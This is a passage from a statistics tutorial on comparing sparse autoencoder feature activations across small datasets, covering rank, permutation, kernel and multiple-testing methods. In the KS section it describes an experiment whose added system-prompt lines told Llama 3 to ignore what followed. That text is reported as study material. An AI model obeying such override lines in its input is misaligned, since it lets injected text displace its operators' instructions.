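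Wang, Chen and Li (2021), in *Truncated Rank-Based Tests for Two-Part Models with Excessive Zeros*, give a large-sample variance proportional to θ(1 − θ + θ²/3), where θ is the firing frequency. At θ = 18/80, the variance is about 53% of its value when the feature fires in every document. Leaving out the correction therefore does more harm for rarer features.

The Mann–Whitney p-value of 0.009 is lower than Fisher's 0.014 because the Mann–Whitney test uses a finer scale, not because the firing strengths contain extra evidence. Fisher's test counts every random 14–4 split as at least as extreme as the observed one. The Mann–Whitney test ranks those splits by firing strength and counts only about half of them. The lower p-value is therefore not stronger evidence of a difference.

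### Firing rate, strength and shape

Two datasets can differ in how often a feature fires, how strongly it fires, or the shape of its distribution. Fisher's test detects only differences in firing rate. If a feature fires in 30 documents on each side but ten times as strongly in the outputs, Fisher's test gives p = 1. The Mann–Whitney test responds to rate and strength together, but it can miss a difference in shape. Suppose a feature fires in all 80 documents, and half the outputs have lower values than every reference and half have higher values. The AUROC is then 0.5, so the Mann–Whitney test doesn't detect the difference. The KS statistic D is also 0.5, which gives p ≈ 0.00007.

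Because of this breadth, the KS test usually has less power than a rank test to detect a simple shift of all values up or down. D also has no sign, so the researcher has to look at the curves to see which dataset has the higher values. It is best to keep the two datasets the same size. *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness* proves that with unequal sizes, at some significance levels, the KS test is less likely to reject the null hypothesis for certain real differences than when there is no difference.

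The t-test can mislead because a few extreme values can dominate the mean of a sparse feature. Suppose the feature in the running example has a value of 2 in all 18 documents where it fires. The mean is 0.7 for the outputs and 0.2 for the references, and a t-test gives p ≈ 0.007. If the value in one output rises from 2 to 60, the difference in means grows, but p rises to about 0.20 because the standard error grows proportionally more. The Mann–Whitney result barely changes, since U rises only from 1,000 to 1,002.

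The t-test can also miss a large difference. If a feature fires in 20 outputs with a value of 1 and in 4 references with a value of 5, both means are 0.5 and t is zero, but Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.0002. Taking logarithms, or log(1 + x) to allow for zeros, makes the t-test less sensitive to extreme values, but the result then depends on the transformation. The KS and Mann–Whitney tests give the same result after any transformation that preserves the order of the values.

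### Two-part tests

A feature that fires more often in one dataset and more strongly in the other is difficult for tests that put all the values on one scale, because the two differences partly cancel. The statistician Peter Lachenbruch proposed a two-part test for such data. It compares the share of zeros and the positive values separately, squares both standardised differences, and adds them:

X² = B² + W²

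B is the standardised difference in the share of zeros, and W is usually a rank-sum statistic for the positive values only. Squaring B and W removes their signs, so differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

The table shows how this affects the running feature. The counts stay at 14 and 4, and only the firing strengths change. All p-values come from shuffling the dataset labels, which accounts for the ties.

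| Firing strength in the four references | Fisher | Mann–Whitney | KS | Two-part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the outputs | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.03 |
| Weaker than in all 14 outputs | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Stronger than in all 14 outputs | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.0001 |

In the bottom row, stronger firings in the references offset some of the evidence from the firing rate, and only the two-part test gives a very low p-value. *Assessment and Selection of Competing Models for Zero-Inflated Microbiome Data* reports the same pattern in simulations. When the share of zeros and the size of the counts changed in opposite directions, methods that modelled all the values together had poor power, while methods that modelled the zeros separately performed well throughout.

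The top row shows the drawback of combining the two tests. B² for the running feature is 7.17. Alone, it would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, but the sum of two squares has to exceed 5.99. If only the firing rate differs, comparing strengths adds noise and no signal. A two-part test is therefore worth using if the researcher has reason to expect a difference in strength and the feature fires often enough in both datasets to measure one. With only four firings in the references, the test would detect only an extreme pattern. If a feature never fires in one dataset, there are no strengths to compare. *Th17-skewed immune response and cluster of differentiation 40 ligand expression*, a study of meningitis in dogs, uses Fisher's test alone in such cases.

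Researchers can get the p-value from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom or by shuffling the labels. *Two-part permutation tests for DNA methylation and microarray data* (Neuhäuser, Boes and Jöckel, 2005) compared the two methods on gene-expression data from ten patients per group. Among 2,215 genes with cut-off values, which play the role of zeros, the chi-squared version gave p ≤ 0.001 for 19 genes, and shuffling gave it for those 19 and 39 more. The longer list does not prove that shuffling is better, because the true differences in these data are unknown. In a simulation without a true difference, both versions had a false-positive rate of 4.9%, and shuffling had at least as much power in all but one of the simulated situations. The paper also cites Lachenbruch's finding that using a KS test for the positive values raises the false-positive rate to about 6.5%.

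The truncated Wilcoxon test instead discards zeros before ranking. It removes documents with zero values, the same share from each dataset, until one dataset has no zeros left. In the running example it removes 26 zeros from each side and compares 14 positive outputs with 4 positive references and 10 zeros. Wang and colleagues calculated that in large samples this test has more power than the standard one in nearly all the settings they examined. They applied it to 60 genera of gut bacteria in 26 healthy children and 85 with Crohn's disease, where more than 62.5% of the values were zero. It identified several genera that the standard rank tests missed.

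With 40 documents per side, their large-sample formula gives p-values that are too small. For the running feature it gives p ≈ 0.0005, but shuffling the labels gives about 0.01, roughly the same as the ordinary Mann–Whitney test, so most of the apparent gain in this example comes from the approximation. The number of zeros the test removes depends on the higher of the two firing rates. A chance excess of firings in one dataset therefore changes both the gap and the number of documents left, which the formula does not account for.

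### Ranking features by a distance

Many SAE comparisons rank features by a measure of distance and do not test them. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far two distributions P and Q are from their average M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With logarithms to base 2, JSD ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. JSD is 0.068 for the running feature when we record only whether it fires.

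In *LatentDiff*, Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) use JSD to compare sets of images. They compute it for each feature from histograms of its values, rank the features, and use the difference in means to decide which set a feature is stronger in. To evaluate the method, they built pairs of image sets with a known difference, such as dogs with surfboards in one and dogs with motorcycles in the other. They measured how closely the best-matching label among the top five features described that difference. The average score was 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.30 for VisDiff, which captions a sample of the images and compares the captions.

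This works without a significance test because the sets are large. Flora and colleagues only used categories with at least 2,000 images. On small samples, a histogram shows differences even when there are none, and more bins produce larger ones. For two datasets of equal size from the same distribution, the average JSD is about

(number of bins − 1)/(2N ln 2)

where N is the total number of documents. With 80 documents and ten bins in use, this is 0.081. A feature that fires everywhere and does not differ between the datasets would therefore, on average, rank above the running feature with its 0.068. With 1,000 images on each side the same noise is only about 0.003, while a concept that appears in 5% of one set and never in the other has a JSD of 0.025.

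Choosing bins is also a problem when most values are zero. Flora and colleagues use the Freedman–Diaconis rule, which makes the bin width proportional to the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. If more than three quarters of the values are zero, as with the running feature (77.5% zeros), this range is zero and the rule gives no usable width. A researcher with a small sample could instead put all the zeros in one bin and the positive values in one or two others, then calculate a p-value by shuffling.

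In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) use a related distance to measure how well single features separate concepts. They take the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a feature's distributions for k concepts, divide it by its maximum, and average the result over all features in the layer. For 14 classes of encyclopedia articles, the score was 0.405 for the ordinary activations of Gemma-2-2B, 0.621 for an SAE with 16,000 features and 0.680 for one with 65,000.

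Some of this increase may come from a rule in the score. Fereidouni and colleagues set the distance to 1, its maximum, if all of a feature's activations belong to a single concept. Many SAE features rarely fire, and a rare feature can meet this condition by chance. With 40 documents in each of two datasets and no true difference, a feature that fires in just three documents will have all three in the same dataset about 24% of the time. All such features would tie for first place in a ranking by this score.

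### KS tests for detecting changed models

Researchers have also used the KS test on simpler properties of text, with much larger samples. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used it to try to detect when a company replaces the language model behind its interface without telling users. They generated fictional reviews, news stories and tweets with five older OpenAI models, measured properties such as each text's word count, sentiment and readability, and ran KS tests on the distributions. As a check, they split each model's texts into two halves of 11,000 and compared how well GPT-2 could predict the texts in each half. None of the five p-values was below 0.05, which is consistent with both halves coming from the same model.

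They then mixed texts from two models in different proportions. With 22,000 texts per sample, the test on word count detected a 2-percentage-point difference in the mix in 84% of comparisons and a 1-point difference in none. Word count was the most sensitive single property, so the test may often have been detecting that one model writes longer texts. That is enough to flag that the model has changed, but a researcher who wants to know how the writing differs would have to control for length.

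The test is this sensitive because the samples are large. With 22,000 texts on each side, the 5% cutoff for D is about 0.013, compared with 0.30 for 40 documents on each side. In another experiment, Dima and colleagues added a line to Llama 3's instructions and generated 3,000 book reviews with each version. One line described the model as the "darkest and saddest" ever and another as the "brightest and happiest", and both began by telling the model to ignore what followed. For each added line, a KS test comparing the reviews' sentiment with that of reviews from the original instructions gave a p-value around 10⁻²⁵. At this sample size, that corresponds to a D of only about 0.14, which is less than half the cutoff for 40 reviews on each side.

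The direction of the change was also unexpected, because both lines made the reviews more negative. Average sentiment was 0.58 with the original instructions, 0.42 with the sad line and 0.48 with the happy one. The KS p-value alone does not show the direction of a change.

Dima and colleagues describe the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which is a common mistake. Their p-values are so small that the mistake doesn't affect their conclusions, but with 40 documents and p = 0.04 it could lead a researcher to claim far too much. They also reject the t-test because their data are not normally distributed, but with thousands of texts a t-test would usually still be valid for comparing means. A better reason to prefer the KS test is that it can detect a change in spread or shape when the means are the same.

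### Choosing a test

With 40 documents in each dataset, Fisher's test is a sensible default for most SAE features. Most are zero in most documents, so the firing rate carries nearly all the information, and the counts are easy to report and check. If firing strength matters, the Mann–Whitney test with the tie correction is a good alternative, and it also gives an AUROC. The KS test is more useful for features that fire in nearly every document.

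| Data and question | Suitable test | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly zeros; does the feature fire more often in one dataset? | Fisher's exact test | Ignores firing strength |
| Many zeros; are values generally higher in one dataset? | Mann–Whitney | Needs the tie correction |
| Many zeros; rate and strength may change in opposite directions | Two-part test, with labels shuffled | Less power if only the rate differs |
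| Few zeros; are values generally higher in one dataset? | Mann–Whitney | Can miss a change in spread |
| Few zeros; any difference in distribution | KS test | Gives no direction |
| Large samples; do the means differ? | t-test | A few extreme values can dominate |

If both datasets answer the same 40 prompts, a paired test is usually better. McNemar's test compares whether the feature fires, using only the prompts where it fires in one response but not the other. Suppose the feature fires in both responses to 3 prompts, only in the output for 11, and only in the reference for 1. The totals are still 14 and 4. If the datasets did not differ, the feature would be equally likely to fire in the output or the reference for each of the 12 prompts where it fires in only one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1, in either direction, would then be about 0.006. For firing strengths,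 the researcher can use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test or a permutation test that randomly swaps the two dataset labels within each prompt.

The researcher should choose the test before looking at the results. Someone who runs four tests at the 5% level and reports the lowest p-value has a false-positive rate of up to 20%, depending on how closely the tests agree.

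## Permutation tests for one feature and for the whole set

A permutation test estimates the null distribution from the same 80 documents, so it needs no separate correction for zeros. It works with any statistic, including one that compares all 65,536 columns at once. It mainly requires that the documents be interchangeable under the null hypothesis.

### The algorithm

Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, trace the method to an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher. A colleague claimed to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and presented them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so someone guessing gets them all right with probability 1/70, or about 0.014.

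For an SAE feature, the steps are:

1. Choose a statistic T, such as the absolute gap in firing frequency, and compute it with the real dataset labels.
2. Pool the 80 documents, label 40 of them "output" at random and label the rest "reference".
3. Recompute T, repeating every part of the analysis that uses the labels. If the researcher picked the best layer, for instance, each shuffle has to pick its own best layer.
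4. Do this B times and count b, the number of shuffles in which T is at least as large as its real value.
5. Report p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

The running feature has a gap of 0.25. About 145 of 9,999 shuffles will produce a gap at least that large, which gives p ≈ 0.015. Fisher's exact test calculates the p-value from all possible shuffles for this statistic, so the two p-values agree up to random error. The reported p-value will usually be between 0.012 and 0.017 with 9,999 shuffles, and between 0.008 and 0.023 with 999.

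The shuffle moves whole documents, so features that fire together in a document still do so afterwards. One set of shuffles is therefore enough to test all 65,536 features, and the largest statistic from each shuffle can be used to correct for multiple tests.

Shuffling also corrects for bias in the statistic, such as the upward bias of the Jensen–Shannon divergence in small samples, because the shuffled values have the same bias as the real one. Ritzwoller and colleagues give an example from basketball. A 1985 study had college players take 100 shots each and found no significant difference between how often they scored after a streak of hits and after a streak of misses. But the measure it used tends to be negative in short sequences even if streaks have no effect. In 2018 two other researchers shuffled each player's shots, recomputed the measure and concluded that streaks were real. A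 later analysis found that this conclusion depended entirely on one player, who had p = 0.0008.

### Why the p-value is never zero

If the null hypothesis is true, the real labelling is just one more random labelling, so the real T is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 values. The probability that it ranks among the top b + 1 is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1), which is the p-value.

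Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that genomics researchers often reported b/B instead. This produces too many small p-values. Although b/B is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that infinitely many shuffles would give, it does not account for the error in that estimate. With 20 shuffles and a 5% level, the false-positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%.

The problem is worse with many tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene differs, about 30 will have b = 0, and b/B gives each of them a p-value of zero. No correction for multiple testing can remove these false positives, because zero multiplied by the number of tests is still zero. With the same number of shuffles, 65,536 SAE features could produce about 65 such false positives.

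*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) describes an equivalent rule, which counts the real labelling as one of the shuffles and then divides as usual. The formula gives p-values that are slightly too large when the same shuffle can come up twice. Phipson and Smyth calculate that for a one-sided test of five observations against five, with 100 shuffles and b = 0, it gives 0.0099, while the exact value is 0.0080. With 40 documents against 40, there are about 10²³ possible splits, so repeats do not matter.

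### How small a p-value can get

With B shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 999 shuffles can never give less than 0.001. More shuffles lower this limit, but the number of documents also limits the p-value. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 documents into two groups of ten. If every output has a higher value than every reference, only the real split and its mirror image are that extreme. The two-sided p-value is then 2/184,756, or about 0.00001, which is the lowest possible for groups of this size. With three documents in each group, the lowest is 2/20 = 0.1, so the test can never be significant at the 5% level.

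Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, chose their number of training runs with this limit in mind. To find out which details of an SAE's training change its results, they trained each version with 13 random seeds and treated each run as one observation. Thirteen is the smallest number of runs per version for which the limit, 2/10,400,600, is below the "five sigma" level of about 0.0000006. In one comparison, two versions reproduced 84.6% and 82.8% of the variance in the activations, and none of the 4 million shuffles produced a gap that large. A gap ten times larger would have had the same p-value, so Baker and Li also report each difference relative to the variation between seeds.

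The smallest possible p-value is larger when a feature is zero in many documents. If a feature fires in 10 of the 80 documents, the most extreme result is that all 10 are in the same dataset, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. For a feature that fires in 18, like the one in the running example, the minimum is about 0.0000006. These minimums apply to any statistic, because swapping two documents with a value of zero doesn't change it.

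### Exchangeability, pairs and blocks

The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, shuffling the labels does not change the probability distribution of the data. When this holds, the false-positive rate is correct at any sample size, even if the values are not normally distributed.

Dependence between documents breaks the exchangeability assumption. Suppose the 40 outputs are five samples from each of eight prompts, and all five samples from a prompt belong to the same dataset. Random shuffling splits them between the two datasets, so the features they share largely cancel out. The shuffled gaps are then too small, which makes the p-value too low. Shuffling tokens instead of documents has the same effect.

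The solution is to shuffle only what would be interchangeable under the null hypothesis, which depends on how the researcher collected the documents:

| Data | What to shuffle | Arrangements | Lowest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 documents from 80 unrelated prompts | Single documents | about 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| One output and one reference for each of 40 prompts | The two labels within each prompt | 2⁴⁰, about 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
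| Five outputs for each of eight prompts, five references for each of eight others | Blocks of five | 12,870 | 0.00016 |
| Five outputs and five references for each of the same eight prompts | The two blocks within each prompt | 256 | 0.008 |

In the bottom row, the researcher could instead shuffle all ten responses to each prompt individually. This gives many more arrangements, but it only tests whether the two sources respond alike to these eight prompts. The test might reject the null hypothesis even if the sources differ in a different way on each prompt, with no overall tendency. Swapping whole blocks is better if the conclusion is meant to apply to other prompts.

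A difference in length or format between the datasets makes the null hypothesis false but does not violate the exchangeability assumption. A significant result is therefore correct, though it may not be interesting.

### When only the spread differs

A permutation test of the difference in means is exact if the two distributions are identical under the null hypothesis. Researchers often want to test only whether the two means are equal. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) shows that the test's false-positive rate can then exceed the chosen significance level, even in large samples.

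Suppose there are m outputs with variance σ₁² and n references with variance σ₂². The true variance of the difference in means is

σ₁²/m + σ₂²/n

Shuffling mixes the two groups, and the shuffled differences have a variance of about

σ₁²/n + σ₂²/m

Shuffling swaps the group sizes in the formula for the variance of the difference in means. This has no effect if the groups are the same size or have equal variances. Suppose, though, that there are 20 outputs with a standard deviation of 3 and 60 references with a standard deviation of 1. The true variance is 9/20 + 1/60 = 0.47, while the shuffled variance is 9/60 + 1/20 = 0.20. Because shuffling underestimates the random variation, the false-positive rate at the 5% level is about 20%. If the 60 references have the larger standard deviation instead, the false-positive rate falls to about 0.3%, and the test misses real differences.

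The remedy is to divide the difference by its estimated standard error:

S = (x̄ − ȳ) / √(s₁²/m + s₂²/n)

where s₁² and s₂² are the sample variances. Both the difference and the standard error have to be recomputed in every shuffle. This "studentised" statistic has nearly the same distribution in large samples whatever the spreads, and the test is still exact if the distributions are identical. Ritzwoller and colleagues checked it on the earnings of men and women in a US survey, after shifting the two groups to have the same mean. In samples of 100 people, the plain difference rejected the null hypothesis too often, and the studentised difference did so at about the right rate.

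For some statistics, such as the median, a permutation test can give too many false positives even when the groups are the same size. Chung and Romano simulated tests of medians on two normal distributions with the same median but different spreads. With 101 observations in each group, the plain test had a false-positive rate of 23% instead of 5%, and studentising reduced it to 6%. With groups of 13 and 21, studentising only reduced the rate from 15.2% to 14.6%, so it does not reliably fix the test for medians in very small samples.

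The AUROC can have this problem as well. If half the outputs tend to score below all the references and half above them, the true AUROC is 0.5, but with 40 documents on each side an unstudentised test rejects that value about 8% of the time. Firing frequencies don't have this problem, because the frequency of a yes-or-no variable determines its whole distribution.

### Comparing all the features at once

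To test whether the datasets differ at all, the researcher needs one number that summarises the difference between two sets of 65,536-number rows. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two documents are:

MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out each document's similarity to itself, so MMD² is the average similarity among outputs, plus the average similarity among references, minus twice the average similarity between an output and a reference. It is close to zero if the datasets come from the same distribution. The usual kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), where σ is typically the median distance between documents in the pooled data. The researcher calculates the similarities of all 3,160 pairs once, and each shuffle only changes which pairs belong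 to which sum. The p-value is again (b + 1)/(B + 1).

A simpler kernel shows what such a test can detect. If each row records only whether features fire, and k(x, y) counts the features that fire in both documents, then MMD² estimates the sum of the squared gaps in firing frequency. Suppose 10,000 features each fire independently in 10% of documents. With 40 documents on each side, chance differences give this sum a standard deviation of about 0.64. A single feature with a gap of 25 percentage points adds only 0.06, so the test would almost certainly miss it. But if 1,000 features each shift by 5 percentage points, they add 2.5, or about four standard deviations, even though few of them would be significant if tested individually. Real features are correlated, which makes the sum noisier, but a joint test is still better at finding many small differences than one large one.

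The energy distance uses distances instead of similarities:

E = (2/(mn)) Σ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ − (1/m²) Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − (1/n²) Σ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖

The energy distance doesn't require choosing a bandwidth, and its p-value comes from the same shuffles. For a single yes-or-no feature, it equals twice the squared difference in frequency, which is 0.125 in the running example, and the permutation test agrees with Fisher's exact test. When the test uses all the features at once, a few with very large values can dominate the distances, so it helps to rescale the columns or use yes-or-no values.

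A classifier two-sample test uses accuracy as its statistic:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[predicted dataset = true dataset]

where N is the number of held-out documents and the bracket counts 1 for each correct prediction. Cross-validation avoids the loss of power from holding out half the documents. The researcher divides all 80 into, say, five parts and predicts each part with a classifier trained on the other four. The binomial p-value no longer applies, because the five classifiers share training documents. A permutation test still works if each shuffle repeats the whole procedure, but 999 shuffles then require nearly 5,000 training runs. This is feasible for a linear classifier on 80 documents. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) used only 60 to 80 shuffles in its permutation tests, and with so few, a p-value can't be lower than about 0.012.

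Some papers report an MMD as a distance. *Hopscotch* (2025) removed attention blocks from Llama 3.1 8B and measured how far its internal activations moved. At layer 19 the MMD from the original model was 0.26, and rescaling the remaining parts reduced it to 0.11. Rescaling helped at that layer, but we can't tell from these numbers how large an MMD two samples from the unmodified model would have. Shuffling the labels would supply that baseline. With very large samples, even a trivial difference is significant, so *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) proposes using MMD to test how close two distributions are instead of whether they are identical.

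### Many single tests or one joint test

The alternative to a joint test is to test every column separately and conclude that the datasets differ if any column passes a corrected threshold. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared the two approaches on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). They altered the test sets by adding noise to images, rotating them, removing some images of one class, or making small changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%) and the number of test images (from 10 to 10,000).

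Before testing, they converted each image into a shorter list of numbers in one of several ways, such as principal components, an autoencoder or the class probabilities from an image classifier. They then ran either a KS test on each number, with a threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of tests, or a single MMD test with a permutation p-value. They also trained a classifier to distinguish original from altered images. The table gives the share of alterations detected, using the best representation for each kind of test:

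| Test images | KS tests on class probabilities | MMD on an untrained autoencoder | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 50 | 47% | 40% | 11% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | not run | 67% |

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that the separate KS tests did as well as MMD despite the strict threshold. This is partly because there are only ten class probabilities, so the correction was mild. But the KS tests also did about as well as MMD on the raw pixels, which required 784 or 3,072 tests per comparison. With 50 images, they detected 26% of alterations and MMD detected 22%.

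The representation mattered more than the test. At 50 images, the KS tests detected 23% of alterations with random projections and 47% with class probabilities. For an SAE comparison, this suggests that if a researcher can name a few relevant features in advance, testing only those will help more than finding a better test for all 65,536. The classifier did poorly below 100 images, so it may also do poorly in a study with 40 documents on each side. It may be mainly useful for describing differences. Rabanser and colleagues looked at the images it most confidently assigned to the altered set, which helped to show what had changed.

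Tests that are sensitive to small differences can detect harmless ones. The tests also found a difference between the original training and test images of MNIST, which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a KS test on them gave p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not harm the image classifier's accuracy.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated part of this study. Most of the large discrepancies it discusses are in KS tests on random projections, whose detection rate at 1,000 images was about 14 percentage points lower than in the original. The reason is unclear. Its results by type of change suggest that the tests differ despite their similar averages. When some classes were missing from the test images, MMD detected the change in 60% of cases on MNIST, and the KS tests in at most 27%.

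Testing each feature separately can also miss a difference in how features combine. Suppose two features each fire in half of the documents in both datasets, but always together in the outputs and never together in the references. Each column looks the same in both datasets, so the ranking by column that Flora and colleagues use would put both features at the bottom. MMD with the exponential kernel can detect the difference, at least if the table has few other columns. *Consistent Nonparametric Different-Feature Selection via the Sparsest k-Subgraph Problem* (Hara, Katsuki and colleagues, 2017) instead takes two features at a time, adds them together with random weights, and averages the KS statistic over many such sums. An SAE with 65,536 features has over 2 billion pairs, so this method is only practical for a short list of features.

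### Tests on language-model data

Recent papers apply these tests to text, though the ones closest to *Failing Loudly* use representations other than SAE features. *ASK-NN* (2026) uses a separate model to convert abstracts into vectors, then compares those written by people with those generated by GPT-4. At moderate sample sizes, most of the tests it examines rarely missed the difference. However, the original version of its own nearest-neighbour test could have a false-positive rate noticeably different from the nominal level on real text, and had to be modified to correct this. Comparing two halves of the reference set, as described earlier, would expose such an error.

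*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) monitors a safety classifier with both kinds of test, a KS test on its scores and an MMD on its internal representations of the texts. The MMD can detect a change in the texts that leaves the distribution of scores the same.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports KS tests on samples of 50 to 10,000 tokens per class, across ten models and eight datasets. Of these tests, 65% were significant, and the median KS statistic was 0.10. By the large-sample formula, a difference of that size needs about 370 independent observations on each side to be significant at the 5% level. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so a test on tokens would need more. A test on 40 documents, each reduced to one number, would almost never detect a difference this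 small.

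## Testing thousands of features at once

If none of the 65,536 features differs between the two datasets, and each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, about 66 features will have p < 0.001 and about 3,300 will have p < 0.05. Roughly 900 will have a p-value as low as the running feature's (p ≈ 0.014). A real table with 80 documents will produce fewer low p-values, because Fisher's exact test cannot give p < 0.001 for a feature that fires in ten or fewer documents. Chance can still produce many more low p-values than there are real differences.

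*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives an example with 10,000 features, of which 100 really differ. Testing each at the 5% level would flag about 495 of the other 9,900, so even if it found all 100 real differences, about 83% of the flagged features would be false positives. Corrections for multiple testing reduce false positives by using a lower p-value cutoff. Some limit the probability of making any false positive, and others limit the share of false positives among the flagged features.

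### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests:

0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻⁷

Each unchanged feature then has a probability of at most 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ of passing. These probabilities add up to at most 5% across all 65,536 features, so the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive, is also at most 5%. This limit holds for any correlation between features, but the cutoff is stricter than necessary if many features fire in the same documents.

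Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the lowest with 0.05/65,536, the next with 0.05/65,535, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni under any correlation and never finds fewer features. With this many tests it rarely finds more, because after 50 discoveries the cutoff has risen by less than 0.1%.

### Controlling the share of false positives

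A researcher who wants a list of features to investigate can usually tolerate a few false ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) method controls the false discovery rate (FDR) at a chosen level q:

1. Sort the m p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Declare the k features with the lowest p-values different.

For 50 discoveries at q = 10%, the cutoff is 50 × 0.1/65,536 ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the Bonferroni cutoff. If nearly all the features are unchanged, about 65,536 × 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 of them will pass by chance, which is 10% of 50. The cutoff depends on how many other features differ. The running feature would count as a discovery only if more than 9,000 features had p-values of 0.014 or lower.

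The FDR is the average share of false positives over repetitions of the study, so it doesn't limit the share on any one list. If no feature differs, controlling the FDR at 10% means that at most 10% of studies will report any discoveries, but every discovery in those studies is false. Correlation between features makes the share vary more from study to study, because features that fire together tend to enter the list together.

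Mathematicians have proved the BH guarantee for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence. SAE features need not meet either condition. In a TopK SAE, for example, a large value for one feature can push another to zero. Carlson therefore rules out methods that assume a known form of dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) method is valid under any dependence, but divides the BH cutoff by

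1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/65,536 ≈ 11.7

For 50 discoveries, BY's division lowers the cutoff to 6.5 × 10⁻⁶. It protects against the worst possible dependence, so BY is usually too strict for real data. A reasonable compromise is to use BH and rerun it on shuffled labels. If BH finds any features in far more than 10% of shuffles, its guarantee has probably failed.

### The maximum statistic

The Westfall–Young method learns the correlation between features from the data. In each shuffle of the dataset labels, the researcher computes the statistic for every feature and keeps only the largest. The corrected p-value for a feature is then

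(1 + number of shuffles whose largest statistic is at least as large as the feature's own) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of shuffles. A feature with a corrected p-value below 0.05 passes. Shuffling preserves the correlation between features, so the cutoff adjusts to it. In an extreme case, the 65,536 columns might consist of 1,000 groups of identical columns. Bonferroni would still use 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, but the shuffles would behave like 1,000 tests and give a cutoff of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

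Bonferroni would also need far more shuffles. A single-feature permutation test takes about 1.3 million shuffles to reach a p-value of 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. With the maximum statistic, 9,999 are plenty to estimate a p-value near 0.05.

The statistic should put common and rare features on the same scale. If it is the raw gap in firing frequency, features that fire in about half the documents have the largest gaps by chance and determine the maximum. A rare feature is then unlikely to pass, even if it fires only in outputs. Taking the lowest Fisher p-value across features in each shuffle avoids this. It is also fast, because each p-value depends only on two counts and can be looked up in a table. The feature in the running example has a p-value of 0.014. Nearly every shuffle will contain some feature with a lower p-value, so its corrected p-value will be close to 1.

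The family-wise error rate is controlled at any sample size if no feature differs between the datasets. If some do, the guarantee still holds for the rest, provided that their joint distribution is the same in both datasets. A step-down version removes the features already found significant and repeats the calculation for the others, and it can find a few more.

Carlson uses a related method that replaces shuffling with a bootstrap, which simulates sampling variation by giving each document a random weight. One application reanalyses an experiment in which some participants read an expert's claim that pent-up demand had caused inflation. The next day, all participants explained inflation in their own words. Carlson recorded which SAE features fired in each of 758 answers and tested the 5,420 that fired at least once. The bootstrap detected 106 differences, slightly more than the 97 detected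 with Bonferroni, because it accounts for correlation between features.

Allowing a few false positives had a larger effect. The k-family-wise error rate is the probability of at least k false positives. Carlson set k = 5, kept this rate at or below 5%, and found 162 differences. In a second experiment, with 673 answers, Bonferroni and the bootstrap each gave 3 differences, while k = 5 gave 17. The researcher has to choose k before seeing the results, because choosing it afterward would invalidate the error guarantee.

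Carlson's smallest sample has 138 emails written by human-resources professionals and managers, some of whom had access to ChatGPT. With k = 5, 128 of 5,435 features differed, including several related to the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". Large differences can therefore remain significant after a correction for thousands of tests, even in a sample this small. However, the bootstrap's guarantee applies only in the limit of large samples, and its proof assumes that log⁵(pn)/n approaches zero, where p is the number of features and n the number of documents. For the emails this ratio is about 3,300. One sample can't show whether the ratio approaches zero, but the theorem offers little reassurance when the value is this large.

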